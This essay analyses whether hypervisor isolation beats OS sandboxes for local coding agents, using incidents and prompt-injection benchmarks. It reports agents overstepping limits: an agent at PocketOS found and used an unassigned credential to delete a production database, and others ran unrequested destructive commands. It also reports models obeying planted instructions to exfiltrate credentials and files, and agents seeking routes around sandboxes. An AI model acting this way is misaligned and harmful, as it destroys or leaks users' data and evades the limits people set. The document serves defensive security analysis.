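# Whether prompt injection and model error justify hypervisor isolation for local coding agents

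## Local coding agents and the boundaries that can confine them

A local coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, edits code and runs commands on a developer's own computer. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. Such an agent can install packages, run tests and use most of the developer's tools, and this access creates the risk. The model may misjudge a task and delete the wrong files. It may follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or code repository, a form of prompt injection. It may also install a malicious dependency, a software package that runs an attacker's code.

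Developers can limit the damage by confining the agent in one of two broad ways. The first relies on the kernel of the developer's machine (the host). The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls every program's access to memory, files, devices and the network. It already restricts ordinary programs, and it can apply stricter rules to the agent. The second way is to run the agent in a virtual machine, which has its own kernel. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, uses the processor's virtualization features to keep the virtual machine separate from the host.

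A virtual machine usually takes more work to set up. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, a guide for Claude Code users, rates the setup effort for the built-in sandbox as minimal on macOS and low on Linux, and for a virtual machine as high. The virtual machine adds some protection against kernel exploits, which use a flaw in the kernel to gain privileges it should have denied. Whether local agents need this protection depends on what attackers do as well as on how the software works.

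### From the model's output to the kernel

When a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test, the model may produce text that includes a structured request to run a command such as `npm test`, which starts a JavaScript project's tests. The model cannot run the command itself. The agent program on the developer's computer reads the request, checks it against its permission rules, may ask the developer to approve it, and starts a shell. The shell starts `npm`, `npm` starts the test runner, and the test runner loads the project's code along with every package that code depends on. One short approved command can therefore run a lot of code that neither the model nor the developer has looked at.

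To read a file or open a network connection, each of these processes must make a system call, a request to the kernel. On an ordinary machine, the kernel allows or denies these calls mostly according to the user account, and all of these processes run under the developer's account. Without a sandbox, the command can therefore read the developer's cloud credentials and the SSH keys that open other machines, alter unrelated projects, edit the files that the shell runs at the next login, and send data to any server. The kernel still blocks access to some things, such as other users' files and full control of the system. To get those, an attacker needs local privilege escalation, which turns an ordinary account's access into control of the whole machine. But on a laptop with one user, most of what is worth stealing is already accessible from the developer's account.

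### What each boundary leaves in reach

| Boundary | What answers the command's system calls | What the command can reach | What an attacker must break to get out |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| None | Host kernel | Everything open to the developer's account | Nothing |
| OS sandbox | Host kernel, with extra rules | Files and network destinations on a list | Host kernel, or a helper program outside the sandbox |
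| Container | Host kernel | The container's own files, shared folders, permitted network | Host kernel, or the software that runs containers |
| gVisor | gVisor, which makes fewer calls to the host kernel | As for a container | gVisor, then the host kernel |
| MicroVM | Guest kernel | The guest's own files, shared folders, permitted network | Hypervisor or its emulated devices, usually after the guest kernel |

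An OS sandbox runs the command on the host kernel but has that kernel enforce additional rules. On Linux, Bubblewrap gives a process a restricted view of the file system and network, seccomp filters the system calls it may make, and Landlock lets a process give up access to files and network ports for itself and its children. On macOS, the kernel checks a process's operations against a Seatbelt profile. Anthropic says that Claude Code's sandbox on Linux runs each command in a separate network space with no connection to the outside. The command's traffic can leave only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays traffic and checks the name of each destination. On macOS, the sandbox uses Seatbelt to block every connection except the one to that proxy by default.

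File and network limits depend on each other. *Beyond permission prompts* (Dworken and Weller-Davies, 2025), the Anthropic post that introduced the sandbox, explains why. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out any SSH key it can read. Without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access, for instance by changing a startup file that an unconfined program later runs.

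If the rules are tight, an attacker inside an OS sandbox can target only a helper program outside it, such as the proxy, or a flaw in the host kernel that the remaining system calls can reach. People who build these sandboxes acknowledge the kernel risk. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a Linux sandbox, built from Landlock and seccomp, for a developer's workstation with an agent on it. It treats the host kernel as trusted and puts kernel vulnerabilities out of scope. The paper concedes that a microVM "remains the right answer" for hostile code from many customers on one machine, although a developer's laptop is not that kind of machine.

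A container also shares the host kernel, but its processes have their own view of files and the network. In practice, it differs from an OS sandbox mainly in the files it starts with. An OS sandbox usually starts with the developer's real file system and restricts access to parts of it, while a container starts with a separate set of files, called the image, and the developer adds folders to it. The agent therefore cannot reach the developer's SSH keys unless someone shares the folder that holds them.

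However, attackers can also target the software that sets up containers. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, cites a 2024 flaw in runc, a program that starts containers on Linux. A crafted container could use the flaw to reach the host's file system. The maintainers have fixed it. Because the flaw was in runc, an attacker did not need a flaw in the kernel. Kernel flaws have also let attackers out of containers in practice, according to *docker sandboxes for agentic ai*, a page in the University of Cambridge's guidebook for its developers.

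gVisor, which Google develops, puts a second kernel between the command and the host without necessarily using a virtual machine. It is a program in user space, outside the host kernel, that carries out Linux system calls itself. When a confined command opens a file, gVisor handles the request, and gVisor in turn makes a much narrower range of calls to the host. An attacker has to take control of gVisor and then find a host-kernel flaw within that narrower range. The price, as Wang and Zheng note, is slower system calls and trouble with some build tools. gVisor runs on Linux and is mostly a tool for servers. In Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering post, the company reports using it for the code that Claude runs on the claude.ai website, where nothing executes on the user's machine.

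A microVM is a virtual machine stripped down so that it starts quickly and emulates few devices. A command run inside it makes system calls to the virtual machine's own kernel, called the guest kernel. An attacker who exploits that kernel gains control of the guest. To reach the host, the attacker must also exploit a flaw in the hypervisor, in a device it emulates, or in a service that crosses the boundary by design, such as file sharing.

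The developer can also enforce some rules inside the guest, but those rules fail if the guest kernel is compromised. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine with six main isolation mechanisms. By Anthropic's count, only two of them operate outside the guest kernel and would still work if an attacker had full control of the guest. Agents often have administrator rights inside their virtual machines, and in those cases the isolation should be judged by the mechanisms outside the guest.

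### Policy and mechanism

A sandbox policy is the list of files, network destinations and credentials that a confined agent may use. The mechanism is what enforces the list, such as Seatbelt, a container or a hypervisor. People often compare mechanisms when the difference that matters is in the policy.

Codex separates policy from enforcement. OpenAI's *Permissions* defines a permission profile as a named policy that combines file rules with network rules. Users can apply profiles on macOS, Linux and Windows, although the underlying enforcement differs. Rashidi's survey similarly distinguishes what an attacker persuades a model to do from what the system then permits. Rashidi argues that hijacking a model achieves nothing if the execution layer blocks the action regardless of intent. But blocking the action requires both a policy that forbids it and a mechanism that reliably enforces that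 policy, and a hypervisor supplies only the mechanism.

Claude Cowork's virtual machine limited network traffic to a list of approved destinations, a form of egress control. The list had to include Anthropic's own servers for the product to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's workspace (the folder the agent may read and change) could carry hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list, so a stronger hypervisor would not have prevented the leak. Anthropic concluded that every function reachable through an approved domain is open to attack, and it fixed the product with a proxy that accepts only the virtual machine's own session token.

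Default policies can also mislead in the other direction, by making hypervisors look better than they are. By default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can read nearly the whole computer. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* listed `~/.ssh/` and `~/.aws/credentials` as examples of what they can read. A typical virtual machine contains neither, because nobody has shared them with it. Someone who compares the two under their default settings would credit the hypervisor with protecting the keys, although a few lines of configuration do the same in the OS sandbox. Anthropic documents a rule that blocks reads from the entire home directory except the project. A fair test applies the same policy to both and measures what protection the hypervisor still adds.

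A sandbox's policy includes its exceptions. Claude Code users can list commands that run outside the sandbox, and Anthropic gives `docker compose`, which starts a set of containers, as an example. An excluded command has the developer's full access, and Claude can edit the workspace file that defines what `docker compose` runs. Claude could therefore get around the sandbox without a kernel flaw, to an extent that depends on which commands the developer excludes.

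An agent can also get past any of these boundaries through a shared workspace. Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically, and to several editor settings inside the project. A developer who shares a writable project folder with a virtual machine should take similar precautions, because code the agent changes in the guest may later run on the host.

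### Linux, macOS and Windows

Containers depend on features of the Linux kernel, and macOS and Windows do not have one. Docker Desktop and similar products therefore run Linux containers on those systems inside a Linux virtual machine, usually without drawing much attention to it. Windows Subsystem for Linux 2 (WSL2), through which many Windows developers use Linux tools, is itself a lightweight virtual machine with a real Linux kernel. (Windows has containers of its own as well, but coding agents seldom use them.)

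The choice between a container and a virtual machine therefore matters mainly to people who work on Linux. There, code that escapes a container through a kernel flaw controls the developer's machine. On a Mac, the same escape gives the code control of the hidden virtual machine, the other containers in it, and any folders the user has shared with it, but the hypervisor still separates the code from macOS. Mac users instead choose between Seatbelt, which relies on Apple's kernel, and some kind of virtual machine.

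Although WSL2 uses a hypervisor, it does little to protect Windows files by default. Microsoft built it for convenience, so a Linux program inside it can open the Windows drives and start Windows programs unless the developer disables that access. Linux programs start Windows programs through a local socket. In mid-2026, Anthropic stated that Claude Code's sandbox blocked this route, but in its October 2026 instructions it stated that the block works only if the user has installed an optional seccomp filter.

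An exploit is evidence only about the kernel it attacks. A Linux kernel flaw is relevant to bubblewrap, Landlock and ordinary Linux containers, but it is not direct evidence about Seatbelt. Sandlock and the runc flaw concern Linux. Cowork's virtual machine runs on macOS and Windows, using the hypervisor each system provides.

### What the products do by default

Codex confines local commands by default. They can write to the workspace and temporary folders but have no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of June 2026. Codex asks the developer before exceeding these limits. The project's Git directory stays read-only. Codex enforces the restrictions with Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap with seccomp on Linux and in WSL2, and a separate sandbox on native Windows. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the restrictions also apply to programs that a command starts, such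 as package managers and test runners. Users can add rules that make chosen files unreadable, or switch to full access, which removes the sandbox.

Claude Code has an OS sandbox but leaves it off until the user turns it on, as Anthropic confirmed in October 2026. The release notes that Anthropic published between 30 October and 10 November list no change to that. Until then the main safeguard is the permission prompt. Once on, the sandbox lets commands write to the working directory and a temporary folder, and it starts with an empty list of network destinations. Four limits matter for what follows:

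- The sandbox covers shell commands only. Claude's own file tools follow permission rules instead, while hooks and local MCP servers (helper programs that give the agent extra tools) run with the user's full access.
- It does not run on native Windows.
- If it cannot start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it.
- When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside.

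Anthropic loosened the rules for that last case between June and October. Its June instructions required the developer's approval for a retry outside the sandbox. By October, the rule depended on the permission mode. In one mode a second model evaluates the command, and in the mode that skips permission prompts the retry runs without approval. Anthropic tells people who use the latter mode to run the entire Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, which applies the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap limits to the whole program. So the company accepts an OS sandbox for unattended work if it contains the whole process. It recommends a virtual machine where a security policy calls for a separate kernel or where no other option meets compliance rules.

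Claude Cowork is one of two products that use a hypervisor as standard. Anthropic says it chose this because Cowork's users cannot be expected to judge shell commands. The first version ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so any failure at startup made the product unusable. Anthropic therefore later moved the part that talks to the model onto the host and kept code execution inside the virtual machine.

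The other is Docker Sandboxes, from the company that makes the Docker container tools, which can run Claude Code, Codex and other agents. Each session gets its own microVM with a private copy of Docker, according to Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026), and the product uses the native hypervisor on macOS, Windows and Linux. In November 2026, Docker summed up the difference from its older product by saying that a container shares the host kernel. That is accurate on Linux, but on a Mac the shared kernel usually belongs to a virtual machine.

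### When a threat justifies a hypervisor

The case for a hypervisor depends on the harm it would prevent that a good OS sandbox would not. A threat supports that case only if five conditions hold.

1. The threat reaches the machine: the harmful command or code actually runs there.
2. A well-configured OS sandbox would stop the harm unless the kernel failed. If the policy permits the harm, a hypervisor with the same policy permits it too.
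3. The attacker has an exploit that works against that machine's kernel, and uses it.
4. The hypervisor then holds.
5. The loss avoided exceeds the cost of the hypervisor, including the developer's time.

The first four are probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it, so they multiply. If L is the loss from a full compromise and C the extra cost of the hypervisor over the same period, the hypervisor pays when

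p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × L > C

The hypervisor's expected saving depends heavily on how often attackers have a working kernel exploit. Suppose, for illustration, that a threat reaches one machine in a hundred each year, the sandbox policy always forbids the harm, nothing escapes the hypervisor, and the loss would be $100,000. If one attacker in a thousand has a working kernel exploit, the hypervisor saves an expected $1 per machine per year. If one in ten does, it saves $100. For a model's unintentional errors, p₃ might be close to zero, but for a deliberate attacker it depends on what kernel exploits cost and who is willing to use them. The following sections test the five conditions against each threat and name the operating system each exploit or escape affects.

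## Destructive commands run by mistake

Coding agents routinely delete things as part of their work, such as when they clear old build folders, remove temporary files or reset test databases. The model can cause an accident without any attacker by running an ordinary delete command on the wrong target, or by deleting something when the task did not call for it.

When a coding agent runs a destructive command by mistake, the path is often wrong. The shell replaces `~` and `$HOME` with the path of the user's home directory before the delete program starts, so one stray character can expand a cleanup from a single folder to the entire home directory. Docker describes a November 2025 bug report in which Claude Code had created a folder literally named `~`. When it later tried to remove that folder, the shell interpreted the name as the home directory. In other cases, the model is wrong about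 what is on the disk. The AI Incident Database (2025) records that Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, deleted a product manager's files after hallucinating a series of file operations.

The model may also add a destructive step to the task. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran "destructive integration tests" that he had not asked for. A model that lacks access to something may find a credential elsewhere on the machine and use it.

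### Deleted home directories

In December 2025, a Reddit user asked Claude Code to clean up the packages in an old repository. The user's post, *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, reproduces the command from the log:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

`rm -rf` deletes folders and their contents without asking for confirmation. The first three names in the command are project folders, and the fourth is the home directory. The user lost the desktop, documents and stored passwords. The account comes from an anonymous post, but this is how the shell normally behaves, and a named user has since reported much the same thing.

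That user was Matt Shumer, a technology investor. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026) dates the deletion to 10 July 2026 and describes the task as another cleanup. A sub-agent reviewing the work reportedly got the value of `$HOME` wrong and ran `rm -rf` on his Mac's home directory. Shumer stopped it, but most of his files were already gone. OpenAI investigated this and similar reports. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted the findings of Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on Codex. The model had tried to point `$HOME` at a temporary folder and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. This happened most often when users had given Codex full access, without its sandbox or its automatic review of risky actions.

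A write limit would have contained both accidents. A program can delete a file only through the kernel, which treats the deletion as a write to the folder containing the file. The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex both limit writes, so `rm` would have reported an error for each protected file and moved on to the next.

`rm` might still have deleted the project. Most developers keep their repositories under the home directory, so the command would have reached the workspace and deleted whatever it was allowed to. In Codex, committed work would have survived because the Git directory is read-only.

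In a virtual machine, `~` means the guest's home directory, so the same command would delete the guest's files and any writable project folder shared beneath that directory. Docker replays the December command in one of its microVMs and reports that it deletes the workspace but leaves the developer's home directory intact. Docker, which sells the product, presents this as a reason to use a microVM. But the developer's files survive because the command cannot write to them, and an OS sandbox can also block those writes.

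Vaughan claims that none of the deletions reported in July happened behind Codex's sandbox or approval settings. The claim fits the mechanism, but it is weak evidence because it covers only about a week of social media posts, and people seldom post about deletions that the kernel blocked. Sottiaux said only that full access was the most common setting, so some deletions may have happened under other settings.

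Neither boundary protects files that the agent is allowed to change. Saw_Moe, a user of Google's developer forum, reported in *Claude deleted my one week work!* that an agent trying to remove one conflicting folder deleted the whole web application around it. An agent that refactors code has to be able to delete project files, so the useful safeguard here is a recent commit pushed to another machine.

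One accident happened with a hypervisor already in place. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* (2026) reports that venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork to tidy his wife's desktop and gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files. It deleted a folder of 15,000 to 27,000 family photos, presumably in a folder he had shared with Cowork's virtual machine. Davidov's instructions limited what Cowork could delete, but the sandbox policy evidently allowed more. He recovered the photos because iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days. Anthropic says Cowork can also share a folder in a mode that allows reading and writing but not deletion, which would suit a job like this better.

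### Deleted production databases

In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost the database behind an online course platform he ran. He describes the steps that led to the loss in alexeyondata's *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform records what it manages in a state file, which Grigorev had left on his old computer. Without that file, Terraform had no record of his existing infrastructure and began to create duplicates.

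Grigorev stopped it and asked Claude to remove only the duplicates. He also gave Claude an archive from the old computer, which contained the missing state file. Grigorev did not notice when Claude unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the live course platform. Claude then proposed `terraform destroy`, saying it would be cleaner to delete the resources through Terraform. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it run. The command deleted the database, the network, the servers and the automatic snapshots. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider, found a snapshot he could not see and restored the database about 24 hours later. Fortune (2026) also traced the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop.

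Neither an OS sandbox nor a hypervisor would have helped Grigorev, because Claude needed his AWS credentials and a connection to AWS to do what he had asked. At the kernel level, `terraform destroy` was a program sending encrypted traffic to an approved destination, and running it under a guest kernel would not have changed that.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. This case is less clear, because the agent used a credential that nobody had given it for the task. The company's founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job in a test environment through the code editor Cursor when it ran into a credential problem. It searched for another access token, found one for the hosting company Railway in an unrelated file, and used it to delete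 the storage volume that held the production database. The deletion took one request and nine seconds. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could delete volumes.

The model produced the confession in Crane's title afterward, when he asked why it had deleted the data, so it is not a record of what caused the deletion. The token and the request are better evidence, and Railway confirms both. Abdelwahab, giving the company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that the token had access to the whole account and that Railway later recovered all the data. Crane wrote that every token had full powers, but Abdelwahab says that Railway offered tokens limited to one project or environment and that the setup process did not make the choice obvious.

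With a suitable policy, either boundary could have protected PocketOS by hiding the token if it was stored outside the project, but neither would have hidden a token inside the project. It is unclear from the two accounts where the token was stored. Blocking network access would have stopped the request, but a developer whose agent works on Railway will normally allow connections to Railway.

In both cases the deletion also removed the visible backups. Grigorev has since added backups that Terraform does not manage, started testing every night that they can be restored, and turned on deletion protection in AWS. He also now runs Terraform commands himself. Railway changed its service so that a volume deleted through its API can be recovered for 48 hours, as was already possible on its website, according to Railway (2026). These measures work wherever the agent runs, as long as its credentials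 cannot also be used to erase the backups.

### Why approval prompts are a weak substitute

An approval prompt lets the developer stop a bad command only if they can recognize it as bad. Grigorev knew about `terraform destroy` in advance and saw nothing wrong with it. Whether the command was harmless or disastrous depended on which state file Terraform would use, and he could not tell that from its text. In an October 2025 case that Docker describes, the developer Mike Wolak had left Claude Code's prompts on, but it still ran a deletion that started from the root of his file system.

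Frequent prompts make this worse. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so the rate does not prove carelessness. But Anthropic also reports that users pay less attention to each prompt as the number grows, which it calls approval fatigue. Experienced users auto-approve about twice as often as new ones. They also interrupt the agent more often, but that is little help against a deletion that finishes in nine seconds.

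An OS sandbox reduces the number of decisions a developer has to make. Dworken and Weller-Davies report that it cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. If that figure holds elsewhere, a much larger share of the remaining prompts would concern something that matters, such as a new network destination. The kernel also applies its rules consistently, however many commands the agent runs.

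A second model can review commands in place of the developer. Anthropic says that Claude Code's auto mode catches about 83% of "overeager" actions before they run, so it misses roughly one in six. Such review is useful when no isolation boundary is available, but that miss rate is high for commands that could erase a home directory.

The remaining permission prompts can still let a command bypass the sandbox, because a tired developer may approve Claude's request to retry a blocked deletion outside it. Anthropic notes that in the first version of Cowork, nothing outside the virtual machine could grant such an exception. That advantage came from confining the whole agent, which Anthropic's sandbox runtime also does without a second kernel.

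### Whether an accident can contain a kernel exploit

The argument that accidents don't justify a hypervisor depends on the claim that an accident never involves a kernel exploit. The incidents above support that claim, since the agents used `rm`, Terraform and a web request with permissions that the developer already had. Two other accidents reached the limits of those permissions. Wolak's logs, from Ubuntu under WSL2, show thousands of "Permission denied" messages as the deletion reached system folders. It destroyed his own files but not the system's. On Windows, a student in the OpenAI forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* reported that Codex deleted about 700 GB across the C: drive. He noticed only when similar errors began to appear. The kernel blocked some of the deletions, and nothing in either account suggests that the agent attacked it.

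A program can hit a kernel bug by chance, although the usual result is a crash. In a virtual machine only the guest would crash, which is a small benefit. A security researcher might also keep working exploits in a repository, where an agent told to run the tests could set one off, but someone with that kind of repository already has a reason to use a separate or virtual machine.

A more serious objection is that agents may look for a way around an obstacle. The agent at PocketOS did something like this when it searched for another token, though the key it found was valid. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal. If a model can also write kernel exploits, it could respond to a blocked command by attacking the kernel, even with no outside attacker involved. That would no longer be a slip like the stray `~/`. Its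 likelihood depends on how well models can exploit kernel flaws and how they behave when a sandbox stops them.

Ordinary errors meet the first of the five conditions, because destructive commands do run on developers' machines. Nobody has published a reliable rate. The Decoder reports that OpenAI described the GPT-5.6 deletions as a handful of extremely rare cases, but the description doesn't include the total number of sessions. The second condition is met for files outside the workspace and for credentials that the policy keeps out of reach. It is not met for the workspace or for remote systems that the agent has permission to change. The third condition, a working kernel exploit, is almost never met, so the strength of the hypervisor hardly matters.

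A hypervisor would prevent little additional loss from mistaken commands, even if accidents were expensive. Suppose one machine in ten had a $100,000 accident every year, an OS sandbox could stop every accident unless its kernel failed, and one accident in a million somehow included a working kernel exploit. A perfect hypervisor would then save one cent per machine per year. Error alone justifies a write limit, narrow credentials and backups that the agent cannot delete, but not a second kernel.

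## Instructions planted in repositories and web pages

A coding agent reads README files, bug reports, web pages and the output of other programs, and strangers can write to many of these. An attacker can plant instructions there and reach a computer without breaking into it first. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection. Unlike a mistaken command, an injected one has a purpose chosen by the attacker, which might be to attack the kernel.

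### How planted text becomes a command

A language model receives its input as one sequence of text, which includes the vendor's instructions, the developer's request and the contents of the files and pages the agent has opened. The agent program labels these parts, but the model relies on training to follow instructions in only some of them, and that training sometimes fails. A sentence in a README that looks like a setup step can therefore affect the model much as a request from the developer would.

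Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug described on a public issue page where an attacker has left a comment. The attack must complete five steps to steal a credential, and a safeguard can interrupt each one.

1. The agent opens the page, and the agent program adds the comment to the model's input. A filter can inspect the text first and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction.
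2. The model takes the comment to be part of its task. Training makes this less likely.
3. The model asks to run a command. A permission rule, the developer or a second model can refuse.
4. The command looks for the credential. The file policy can keep it out of reach.
5. The command sends the credential to the attacker. Egress control can block the connection.

Filters, training and review depend on the judgment of a model or a person, so they will sometimes fail. File policy and egress control apply fixed rules, whatever text influenced the model. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* notes that reviewing commands cannot replace these rules, because the agent program has no control over the programs that an approved command starts.

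Wang and Zhang tracked planted text through multi-agent systems in 950 runs with five models. They recorded whether the text reached a model, survived, passed to another agent and led to an action. Every model was fully exposed to the text, and the models differed only in the later stages. Planning for an agent that has read hostile text is therefore more realistic than trying to keep all such text away from it.

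NVIDIA lists several sources of planted instructions, including pull requests, Git histories, responses from MCP servers, and files such as `CLAUDE.md`, which agents read as standing instructions. Text planted in a standing instruction file can take effect again each time the agent starts. Checking the tool that fetches the text does not make the text safe. Anthropic notes that a GitHub connector can pass malware checks and still load a poisoned README into the model's input.

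The security firm Zenity demonstrated such an attack in August 2025, according to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*. A planted ticket in Jira, a program for tracking tasks, caused the code editor Cursor to run code that could extract credentials from the developer's files. Zenity's co-founder, Michael Bargury, calls defenses based on training and filters "an imaginary boundary". That is too dismissive, since training has greatly reduced the success rate of these attacks, but he is right that training doesn't guarantee protection.

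### How often the attacks succeed

Many of the published rates come from tests by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Anthropic reports that on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, and around 5–6% of the time when they had 100 attempts and could adapt each one. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives much higher success rates against an older model on a Gray Swan benchmark, 4.7% for one attempt and 63% for 100. The attacks may not have been the same in both tests.

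Anthropic has since retired the Agent Red Teaming benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. The replacement builds on a public competition in which participants tried to hijack agents without the user noticing. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and none of the models resisted them all.

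For the benchmark, participants attacked models in 28 new scenarios, including coding, and the organizers kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across different models. Anthropic published results in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the model's safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a larger set of 1,810 attacks, some from a later round. In December 2026, Gray Swan began publishing its own tracker, which iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* summarizes. The table shows the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

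| Test | Model | Success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1,130 attacks | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| 1,130 attacks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Anthropic |
| 1,130 attacks | Meta's Muse Spark | 16.5% | Anthropic |
| 1,130 attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| 1,810 attacks | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| 1,810 attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | iAfrica |
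| Gray Swan's tracker | Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | iAfrica |

The rates are comparable only within the same test. GPT-5.6 Sol has different results in the two tests because Anthropic and OpenAI used different sets of attacks. The safeguards also differed. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on.

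The choice of model matters a lot. Nemotron is an open-weight model, which users can download and run themselves. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for another open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A developer who connects such a model to a coding agent should assume that planted instructions will often work.

Anthropic's coding test gives the attacker more help. It uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that practices on 40 scenarios with earlier models and then makes 200 attempts per scenario against the new model. With extended reasoning on, Opus 5 failed in 0.56% of attempts and at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Filtering the tool results reduced this to 0.18% and 4 scenarios. Without extended reasoning or filters, Opus 4.8 failed in 17.44% of attempts and at least once in 38 scenarios.

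Successful attacks on Opus 5 were concentrated in a minority of scenarios. If every attempt had the same 0.56% chance of success, attacks would have succeeded at least once in about 27 of the 40 scenarios. They succeeded in only 13, at an average rate of about 1.7% per attempt. An attacker who learns which tasks are weak can therefore do better than 0.56%. However, Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the target's setup and that they risk detection each time they try.

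The same system card reports that no attacks succeeded in a browser test with auto mode on, across 129 scenarios with 10 attempts each. Without the added safeguards, 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. The test covers web pages in Claude Cowork, and a shell gives an attacker different opportunities. Even if all the attempts were independent, zero successes in 1,290 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.2%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that OpenAI admitted in December that the problem may never be fully solved.

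Attackers are improving as well. OpenAI has trained a model called GPT-Red to find injections automatically. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that the model succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios it had not trained on, while human testers succeeded in a small share of them. In ten data-theft tasks against a Codex command-line agent, GPT-Red extracted sensitive data in more cases than an ordinary model prompted for the same job. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal and trains its production models on the attacks. In OpenAI's own test of indirect injection, the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21% with Astra.

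None of these tests measures how often a developer's agent encounters planted instructions, so they can't provide the yearly probability that a threat reaches the machine. They do show that a low success rate per attempt offers less protection than it seems to, because an attacker can publish a text once and wait for many agents to read it. If 10,000 agents read a text that works 0.2% of the time, it hijacks about 20 of them.

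### The phished employee

In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested whether an attacker could deliver malicious instructions through the user. The researcher sent an employee an email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The employee ran it. Among routine setup steps, the prompt asked Claude to read the file that holds credentials for Amazon's cloud, encode the contents and send them to an outside server. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of those runs.

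The exercise shows that once the user has pasted the text, the model may offer almost no resistance. It doesn't show how often phishing works, because it involved one employee and one prompt. Many defenses against injection look for a mismatch between the agent's actions and the user's request, such as an agent reading credentials when a developer asked for a summary of a web page. Here Claude did exactly what the user had asked, so there was no mismatch. Filters on tool results could not help either, because the instructions were in the user's message. Anthropic observes that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing.

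Low published rates for "direct" injection do not contradict this result. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a low failure rate for the model on direct attacks and a higher one on attacks through tools and outside content. OpenAI uses "direct" to mean a user's attempts to override developer or system instructions. The phishing prompt could work just by looking like an ordinary task, without overriding any instructions.

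Either a file rule that hides the credentials or egress control that blocks the outside server would have stopped the theft. Claude Code's defaults might not have. The developer would have to add the file rule, and although the sandbox would interrupt the upload, a developer who believes a colleague wrote the prompt might approve the new destination. NVIDIA recommends that companies set lists of forbidden files and destinations that users cannot override, which would prevent this kind of theft.

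A virtual machine without the credentials would have done no better than an OS sandbox that hides them, because the attack used ordinary commands and did not target the kernel.

The prompt later nearly became an indirect injection when Anthropic's staff shared it for discussion in the company's Slack, which internal agents read. Someone noticed the risk, and the staff added a marker to the thread so they could tell if an agent picked up the text.

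### Data that leaves through an approved destination

Egress control stops a theft only if the attacker has to send the data to a blocked destination. In the Claude Cowork leak, Claude uploaded the user's files to Anthropic's servers, which had to be on the approved list. The attack did not break out of the virtual machine, so the user's credentials stayed on the host and the attacker got only files from the folder shared with Cowork. This could still be a serious loss for someone who keeps confidential work in that folder.

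Anthropic's servers could not detect the theft either, since the request carried a valid access key. Anthropic therefore put the proxy that now checks session tokens inside the virtual machine, where it can identify the session each request comes from. But code with full control of the guest could presumably get around the proxy. The hypervisor would still protect the host's other files, but it would not stop the workspace files from being sent out. Willison had written about the same upload route before Anthropic published its account.

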